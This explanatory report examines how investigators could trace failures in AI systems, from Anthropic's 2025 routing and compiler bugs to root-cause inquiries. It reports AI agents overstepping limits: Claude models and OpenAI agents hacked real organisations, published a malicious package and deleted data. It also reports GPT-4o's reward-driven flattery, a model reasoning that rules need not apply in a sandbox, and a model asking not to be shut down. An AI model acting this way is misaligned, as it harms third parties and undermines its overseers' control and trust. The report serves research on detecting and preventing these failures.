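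One fault was in the routing. From 5 August, some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with room for a million tokens of text. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made this much more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a wrong server that had answered a customer once would probably answer the follow-up questions too. As a result, some customers got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

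A second bug corrupted the text itself. On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers that occasionally made them give a high probability to a next token that should have had almost none. A customer who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

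The compiler bug had a longer history. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip and rearranges the arithmetic to make it faster. Anthropic's models computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU compiler converted some of the later steps to a more precise 32-bit format and left others in 16 bits. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3008. In 32 bits the first is higher, but in the 16-bit format both round to about 0.3008. Two steps could therefore disagree about which token was most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was excluded from selection.

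Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and written a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it deployed code that dealt with the mismatch in precision, and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in another step, a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely candidates, but it returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

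### Why the company took weeks to find them

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also recounts that the complaints were at first hard to tell apart from the usual ones. Anthropic tested new software with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released it to a small group of servers first. None of this caught the problem, partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated mistake. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change.

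Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting Anthropic engineers' access to the customer conversations they needed, especially those that customers had not submitted as feedback. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, detailed reports from users helped the company identify and isolate the bugs. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared, and finished on its own service on 16 September and on Amazon's cloud service on 18 September.

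The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually wrote a short program that triggered the fault on a TPU but gave the right answer on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the Google engineers who had developed the approximate method. It also replaced that method with an exact one, which was slightly slower. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

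To do the same, an investigator would have needed the sampling code and its history, a dated list of every deployment, TPUs to run tests on, samples of bad conversations, and authority to reverse a change on live servers. The weights alone would not have been enough, because a university team running a perfect copy of Sonnet 4 on its own GPUs would have found nothing wrong with it.

### How many queries it takes to notice

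Researchers can use statistics to detect from outside that something has changed, but the number of queries they need depends heavily on how common the fault is. Anthropic did not publish error rates for the misrouted requests, so the error rates in this example are hypothetical. If a normal server gets 10% of a set of test questions wrong and a wrongly chosen server gets 50% wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall error rate from 10% to 10.32%.

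The investigator compares a group of answers from before the change with a group from after it. The usual approximate formula for the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives a power of 80%, meaning that the test catches a real change of this size four times in five. Here are the results for the shares that Anthropic reported.

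| Service and period | Share misrouted | Overall error rate | Queries per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 16.4% | 435 |
| Anthropic's own service, from 5 August | 0.8% | 10.32% | 140,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 10.07% | 2.7 million |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | 10.0002% | More than 550 billion |

The formula squares the difference between the error rates, so detecting a fault one-tenth as common takes about a hundred times as many queries. At a cent per query, the two groups of 140,000 would cost $2,800, which many academics could afford. Two groups of 2.7 million would cost $54,000. On Google's service, no outsider could have detected the fault this way, however much they spent.

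Timing is a difficulty as well as money. The worst hour needed only 435 queries, but the investigator would have had to send them during that hour. A more serious problem is that nobody who starts work after the complaints can collect answers from before the fault. A team could instead compare Anthropic's own service with Vertex AI, which had almost no misrouting, but any difference might have come from something else that differed between the two platforms.

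The formula also assumes that each query is misrouted independently, which isn't true under sticky routing. Someone who sent all 140,000 queries in one long session would probably have reached only healthy servers. An investigator who knew about the stickiness could instead have opened 375 separate sessions and asked 20 questions in each. If each session stays on one server, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands on a wrong server. A session there has an 87% chance of getting eight or more answers wrong, while a session on a healthy server does so about once in 2,400 tries. This design has roughly a 93% chance of flagging at least one bad session with only 7,500 queries, and the investigator can ask more questions in any suspicious session to rule out chance. The statistics are undergraduate material, but using so few queries depends on knowing how the routing works, which an engineer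 could explain to an outside team in five minutes.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported a new round of complaints about Claude's performance. Anthropic explained the problems nine days later in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in the product built around the model, not in the weights or the serving software.

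On 4 March, after some users had waited so long for answers that the program appeared frozen, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but most users kept the new default, and many found the agent less intelligent. The company restored the old setting on 7 April.

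On 26 March, Anthropic changed its software to save computing time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn from then on. Claude kept working but lost track of why it was doing what it was doing, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company hid it from the staff who were looking for it. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

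On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed that the new line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they removed it on 20 April.

Developers who used Claude through Anthropic's ordinary programming interface, or API, were unaffected. Academic tests of closed models nearly always go through an API, so an academic monitor could have run all spring without detecting the faults. To catch them, a team would have had to test Claude Code as customers used it, with its default settings and with breaks of more than an hour. Such tests are expensive because each trial is a whole programming task. By the formula above, detecting a fall in the success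 rate from 50% to 47% takes about 4,350 tasks per group.

Outsiders had an advantage that they had lacked in 2025, because Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer. A skilled user could in principle have compared successive versions of the program and recorded what each one sent to Anthropic. Academic machine learning researchers also routinely perform ablations, in which they remove parts of a system one by one to see which matter.

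### Academic tests for a changed model

Researchers have developed better tests than counting wrong answers. Most compare the distribution of a model's outputs and don't require anyone to mark the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test. The investigator collects answers to the same prompts from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

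Their test needs a measure of how alike two answers are. A simple one, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also adopts, counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The investigator then computes

D = (average likeness within set A) + (average likeness within set B) − 2 × (average likeness between A and B)

If both sets came from the same model, answers resemble each other about as much across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To judge whether a value of D is large, the investigator shuffles all the answers into two random sets many times and recalculates D each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

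The Stanford team's test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, such as compressing the weights or training the model further, when it used an average of ten answers per prompt. The team then tried it on commercial services that sold access to four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers did not match those of the weights Meta had released.

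A mismatch like this does not show that a company cheated. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that two copies of the same model could differ a lot under this test, even with a reputable provider, because different serving software does the arithmetic differently. The paper concludes that such tests "cannot be fully trusted". It also examined a provider that swaps in a cheaper model for only some requests, which weakens the test much as the low misrouting rate does in the table above. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for providers who try to evade detection in this way. The investigator sends ordinary-looking prompts, takes one answer to each, and ranks it among many answers generated by a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks clustered at one end indicate a different model. *API-TAIL*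 (2026) does not need the extra answers, because it directly measures how improbable the provider's answers are under the claimed model.

All of these methods need a trusted copy of the model, so they suit open-weight models but are nearly useless for closed ones, where an outsider can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that makes such comparisons. Every hour for more than four months, it requested a single token from each of 189 services run by 10 providers, along with the probabilities that some providers report with their answers. It flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details.

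Many services do not report probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which the model gives two next tokens almost equal probability. A tiny change in the weights or the arithmetic can change which token the model outputs, so repeating the same few prompts is a sensitive test for such changes that needs only the output. In the paper's tests, this method performed about as well as methods that use the probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that does not.

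Universities are well suited to running a network of such monitors, which would cost little and require nobody's permission. It would give later investigators measurements from before a failure, which they otherwise lack. If it had dated a change to 29 August 2025, someone at Anthropic might have looked at that day's deployments sooner. But a probe sent once an hour would have reached the misconfigured servers only four or five times in the 24 days before misrouting became common. The alarm also doesn't show whether a change is for the worse. A move to new chips could set it off without harming any customers. Such moves may become more frequent, since Anthropic now runs Claude on four families of chips, according to a roadshow video that Willison transcribed.

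### The dispute over GPT-4

Researchers can also detect a real change and misread it. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The March version was right 97.6% of the time when asked whether a number was prime, and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse, as some customers had suspected for months.

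Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton replied within days that every number in the test was prime. When they added composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither seemed to be working out whether a number was prime. A model that always says "prime" scores 100% on a test of only primes and 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. The June version scored worse on writing programs because it had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure even if the code inside was correct.

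Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the paper had shown a change in behaviour (what a model tends to do when asked), not a loss of capability (what it can do if prompted well). Chen and colleagues later repeated the prime test with composite numbers included and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%. They attributed it partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. The original figures were badly misleading, but there was a real drop, and it was still mostly a change in behaviour.

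Investigators need to distinguish a change in behaviour from a loss of ability, even if customers may not care, because the two have to be traced in different places. Formatting marks or a reluctance to reason can come from a system prompt or a default setting, as they did in Claude Code in 2026, and a company can fix them in a day. If the ability has gone, the investigator has to look at the weights or at damaged serving software. Academics with black-box access can tell the two apart by varying the prompt, marking the answers by hand and including questions that cover every possible correct answer. Neither side could have compared OpenAI's March and June versions if the company had not kept both on sale.

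### Proving which model answered

Statistical tests give probabilities, and a determined provider can try to fool them. Model version attestation would settle exactly which model produced an answer by providing a dated, verifiable link between the two. In November 2026, a team from Anthropic and several universities made a serious advance towards this with FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

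The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights that it cannot later match to different ones. It then attaches to each answer a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make, and one commitment covers some 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds, so a university could easily check the proofs.

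The provider has to do much more computation, because producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing the answer. This is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. No company will prove every answer, but it might prove a random sample. Proving one answer in a thousand would add 7 to 10% to the GPU bill. If 0.8% of answers came from the wrong model, about 375 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The customer or an auditor would have to choose which answers to check after the provider had sent them. Otherwise, the provider could use the right model only when it expected a check.

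Several other groups are working on the same problem. *Sable* (2026) proves a model's arithmetic to the last bit, but its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's and do not provide the same secrecy. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the large multiplications inside the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) is faster but gives weaker guarantees.

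However, the arithmetic has to be exactly repeatable. In ordinary serving software it is not, because the rounding in one customer's answer can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. Engineers can remove that variation, but one early attempt reduced speed by around a fifth. People also have to trust the proof system itself. FlashProve's designers proved its main guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec notes that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Academics are well placed to do this, and researchers from MIT and EPFL in Switzerland helped to build the system.

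Attestation would let an incident investigator establish whether the model on sale now is the one that did the harm, which the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case could not do. It would also have exposed corrupted arithmetic like that of August 2025, in any step the proof covered, because a wrong calculation cannot yield a valid proof. It would not have helped with the Claude Code failure in the spring of 2026, because the right weights were correctly computing answers to a bad prompt and every proof would have passed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask for attestation of the settings and documents as well as the model, and the Claude Code failure is a good argument for this wider version.

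### From measurement to cause

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, researchers also measured the failure from outside before others examined the software to explain it. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. They could not explain the difference. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new cars, it admitted that the engine software detected the official test and behaved differently during it. Moritz Contag and colleagues, a mostly academic team from Bochum and San Diego, later obtained copies of the software and worked out how it did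 this.

In the car case, academics measured the failure and, once they had the software, found the fault in it. A determined researcher can extract software from a car, but serving software stays in the company's data centre, so an AI investigator cannot trace a discrepancy to its cause unless the company or a court grants access.

Inside the company, the most useful people would probably be specialists in distributed systems, numerical analysis and compilers rather than AI researchers. The routing bug was a problem in distributed systems, the study of how groups of computers work together. A specialist would trace individual requests through the routers, compare error rates across servers and match complaints to deployment dates. The disagreement between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers belongs to numerical analysis, the study of how rounding errors grow and when they change a result. A compiler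 researcher would know how to shrink a failing program to the few lines that still trigger the bug, and how to run the same code through different compilers to see which gives a different result. In work published in 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah found more than 325 unknown bugs in C compilers by generating random programs and comparing the results.

Any large computer science department has people with the basic skills in these fields, but few of them will have debugged a TPU or a service with millions of users. They would need a few days with the company's engineers to learn how its system works. The company would also have to supply the code, the deployment history, isolated test servers with each kind of chip, and someone with the authority to reverse a change.

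They could then narrow the search by checking where a prompt fails. If it fails on some servers but works on others of the same type, the likely cause is the routing or a configuration. If it fails on every TPU but works on every GPU, the team should look at the compiler and the arithmetic. If it fails everywhere, they can remove the system prompt and the scaffolding and send the bare request to the weights on a simple, slow and well-tested set-up. If it still fails, the fault is in the weights, and the team has to examine how the developer trained them.

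## Tracing bad behaviour to training

If a model fails on every kind of chip and even without its system prompt, its training probably caused the failure. Investigators then want to know which data or rewards were responsible, and whether the developer can correct the behaviour without causing a new problem.

### How rewards taught GPT-4o to flatter

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic is a good example of how rewards can teach a model unwanted behaviour, because OpenAI described the rewards in a post of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI scored each response with several reward signals and decided how much each signal counted. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

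Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the older signals give a frank answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while users give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If only the older signals count, the frank answer scores higher. If the developer gives the users' ratings a weight of 30%, the frank answer scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9.

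A gap of 0.1 looks harmless, but training can amplify it. Many versions of reinforcement learning also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, with a strength usually written β. If training runs to completion and these are the only two answers,

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

With β at 0.02, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148, so the model now gives a flattering answer 89% of the time, up from 5%.

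OpenAI thought that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before release, results from the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

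The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the users' ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

### What a root-cause inquiry needs

METR set out what such an inquiry requires in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also have complete transcripts or the original test environments, interview staff, and use classifiers (AI models with written instructions on what to look for) to count similar incidents in the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also calls for retraining with parts of the data removed (ablation). It expects a full inquiry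 to take weeks or months.

| METR's requirement | Hugging Face inquiry by METR and Redwood staff | Anthropic's study of its own four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Run the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the agents | Yes |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the agreed dates | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers | Its own staff did the study |
| Classifiers over training data | No | Yes |
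| Retraining with data removed | No | In part: one run with training tasks added |

Wijk and colleagues did not pursue an obvious lead in the Hugging Face inquiry because the agreement with OpenAI excluded training. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many agents took assignments from strangers on a message board. Running a classifier over the training transcripts from May and June, when agents were already using such boards, might have shown whether agents that used one scored higher than those that did not. OpenAI also removed from the published account some details of how it had trained the unreleased model.

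### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic had nearly everything on METR's list when it investigated its own models, but found no single root cause. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million that needed it, and found nothing else as serious.

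All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into one outside system and stopped when it worked out that its surroundings were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after its intended target went offline, though it had tried to abandon the task.

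Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In a full assessment in September, it said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

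Anthropic changed its mind largely because it could rerun the models. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and they classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated the systems as real in about 1% of its steps. In another test, engineers reran the model from just before it chose its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replies in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before.

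Another test examined how the timing of a reminder to stay within the exercise affected Mythos 5's tendency to continue what it was doing. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Ezell and colleagues distinguish causes in the system itself, such as its training data, from causes in the context of a particular run, and tests like these help to separate the two. An academic could run them without seeing any training records if they could query the same model with edited transcripts.

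### Searching the training records

Anthropic then looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, which is reasoning that justifies ignoring a rule or evidence that the model should stop. It built 12 simulated scenarios, ran each five times on every model, and had a grader score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Most of the older models, back to Claude 4, averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, well above the earlier Mythos Preview's 2.4. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6.

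Anthropic also compared checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training. Opus 5 averaged 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and 1.7 near the end, so its biased reasoning faded during that stage. Nobody was tracking biased reasoning at the time, and Anthropic could measure it afterwards only because it had kept the checkpoints. If a behaviour appears once and then stays, investigators with many checkpoints can find when it began by testing the middle one, ruling out half the run and repeating. Six rounds are enough to find the right interval among 64.

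Anthropic used classifiers to examine Mythos 5's training episodes. They flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. In the largest group, about 42% of flagged cases, the model broke a rule on the reasoning that the tests would not check. In about 0.025% of all episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes came mainly from flawed computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, Mythos 5 decided to pay with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

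Finding something this rare is a statistical problem as well as a computing one. If 0.025% of episodes are true cases and a classifier wrongly flags just 1% of the rest, it produces about forty false alarms for every true case. Researchers have to check a sample by hand and use it to correct the estimate, as social scientists do with other machine-made labels.

Anthropic infers from the flat or falling rates that its training tasks did not directly reward biased reasoning. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the tasks could have rewarded such reasoning while something else held its rate down. A more direct test would compare the scores of flagged and unflagged attempts at the same task. If the flagged attempts scored higher on average, training was encouraging them, even if the overall rate did not rise. An outside statistician could check this from a table of labels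 and scores, without the model's weights or the text of the tasks.

How often a model used the excuse in training is also a poor predictor of its later behaviour. Late in training, on the computer tasks where the excuse was most common, Opus 5 used it in an estimated 0.21% of episodes and Mythos 5 in 0.14%. Yet Mythos 5 behaved much worse in later tests. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild cases in training relate to the severe case in the incident.

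### The training tasks that Anthropic left out

The most informative evidence about Mythos 5 came from a choice Anthropic's staff made before its release between two versions they had trained. The first version's training included some early tasks meant to teach the model its limits, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. The second version's training left these tasks out and penalised the model for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

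After the incidents, Anthropic took a copy of a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of these tasks. The checkpoint had averaged 5.2 on the biased-reasoning scale. The new copy ended at 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that contributed to the model's behaviour.

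But the experiment shows more about the remedy than about the origin of the habit. The checkpoint already scored 5.2 before the two copies were trained separately, so the habit began earlier. The penalty for unnecessary questions is another possible cause, since a model that has learned not to bother its user may be less inclined to ask whether a target is allowed. Training another copy without the penalty, and with everything else unchanged, would test this.

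As with GPT-4o, there was a weak warning before release, and the company prioritised what people liked using. An investigator could learn this from interviews, meeting notes and test reports, without needing chips or model weights. Historians and organisational researchers routinely do this kind of work, and it may well be where outsiders can contribute soonest.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent inquiry by METR. METR is to have eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's other recent work on Anthropic is separate from this inquiry. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR researchers had received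 much wider access to the company's systems. Four days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, but they based it only on Anthropic's August report and did not have that wider access.

### Tracing an answer to particular data

Investigators sometimes want to know which training examples lie behind a harmful answer. They could delete one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but no one can afford to do this for billions of examples. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang of Stanford brought it into modern machine learning in 2017. The influence of a training example z is

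I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and f measures the bad behaviour, such as the log-probability of the harmful answer. ∇f(θ) is the direction of change in the weights that would increase f fastest. L(z, θ) is the model's error on the example z, and ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, so training on the example moves the weights the opposite way. H is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the error on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move. The formula estimates how much the bad behaviour would increase if the example counted slightly more in training, allowing for the effect of the rest of the data.

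For a model with a single weight, if ∇f is 2, H is 4 and ∇L is −6, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−6) = 3. The result is positive, so the example encourages the behaviour. With 1,000 training examples, deleting this one would lower f by about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.003.

For a model with 70 billion weights, the matrix H has about 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models of up to 52 billion weights. In one test, they studied an answer in which a model asked not to be shut down. The most influential training passages mostly shared words with the answer in a model with 810 million weights, but in the largest model they shared its themes, such as survival and human-like feelings in machines. A small model therefore may not learn a behaviour from the same data as a large one.

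Juhan Bae and colleagues, mainly at the University of Toronto, showed in 2022 that influence estimates for neural networks often differ from what happens when researchers delete an example and retrain. Reinforcement learning makes tracing harder because the model generates much of its own training data. Deleting one episode slightly changes how the model behaves in the next, and every later episode may change too.

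For open models, researchers can also use a simpler tool, OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. It searches trillions of words of training text for exact matches with a model's answer. A match shows that the passage was in the training text, but not that it caused the answer.

### The price of retraining

Ablation gives stronger evidence than attribution because it changes the suspected cause and observes the result. It is also much more expensive. When a model predicts a token, each weight takes part in about two arithmetic operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The usual estimate for pretraining is therefore

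operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 running at a realistic 40% of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so one run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that is close to $9 million. All of Isambard-AI would take 33 days, and an academic with four chips would take about 125 years.

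Frontier models need far more computation. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is roughly eighty times as much as the 70-billion-parameter run and would occupy Isambard-AI for more than seven years. Leading models since then have probably used even more.

One retrained copy may not settle the matter either, because two training runs can differ by chance. Anthropic faced this when it compared its two versions of Mythos 5. Using the same standards as for the query counts (a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power), the number of runs needed for each version is

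n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the usual variation between runs and d is the difference to detect. If the two are equal, each version needs 16 runs. No company will train a frontier model 32 times to settle a question like this.

Investigators can use much less compute by starting from a late checkpoint, as Anthropic did, or by working with small models. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes only about 83 chip-hours. At that size, all 32 runs would use about a quarter of the entry-level allocation on Britain's public computers.

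### Universities that train large models

Some academics have trained models at the larger scale. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. They used up to 4,096 chips at once on Alps, a public supercomputer. Marin, an open project led from Stanford, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 6.4 trillion tokens, using chips lent by Google. Ai2 works closely with the University of Washington on the OLMo series, and Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is about the same size as Marin's model.

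| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate, all training) | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ |

These teams publish far more about what went wrong than the companies do. The Swiss team reported tracing slowdowns to data storage and chip drivers. Marin posts its plans and training logs publicly as it works. During its 32-billion-parameter run, the model's error jumped repeatedly, and when milder remedies failed, the team changed part of the network's design midway. Later the error shifted again for no obvious reason. The team traced this to a faulty method of shuffling the data, replaced the method and repeated the last stage. It also found that questions from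 a mathematics test had got into the training text. For OLMo 2, Ai2 linked sudden jumps in error to passages with long repeated sequences and filtered those passages out.

A few dozen people outside the big companies know how to recognise when a training run is going wrong and how to find the fault. They would be the obvious people for a government to call first if it needed help with a problem in pretraining.

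They have less experience with reinforcement learning, which is the more probable source of the recent incidents. The Apertus team finished its model with example answers and preference ratings, but did not train it to act as an agent over long tasks. Ai2 went further with Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, extending a reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 chips (about 113,000 chip-hours). The larger British allocation would have covered this extension. But the run mostly rewarded answers to mathematics, programming and instruction-following problems.

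In July 2025 Agentica, a Berkeley project, and the company Together AI trained DeepSWE, a programming agent based on an open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained it on 4,500 programming tasks, using 64 chips for six days, or about 9,200 chip-hours. A British team could have done this on an entry-level allocation of computing time.

Academic training experiments still differ greatly from training at a frontier company. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the PyPI incident, and the four incidents involved runs of 10 to 34 hours. Companies train on many kinds of tasks, some with faults the companies discover only later, and on ratings from an enormous number of users. No university has a record of how an agent changes over millions of such episodes. Academics who have run smaller versions would recognise the method, but they would need help from the company's engineers to tell whether an oddity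 in training was ordinary or had caused the bad behaviour.

### Whether small models can stand in

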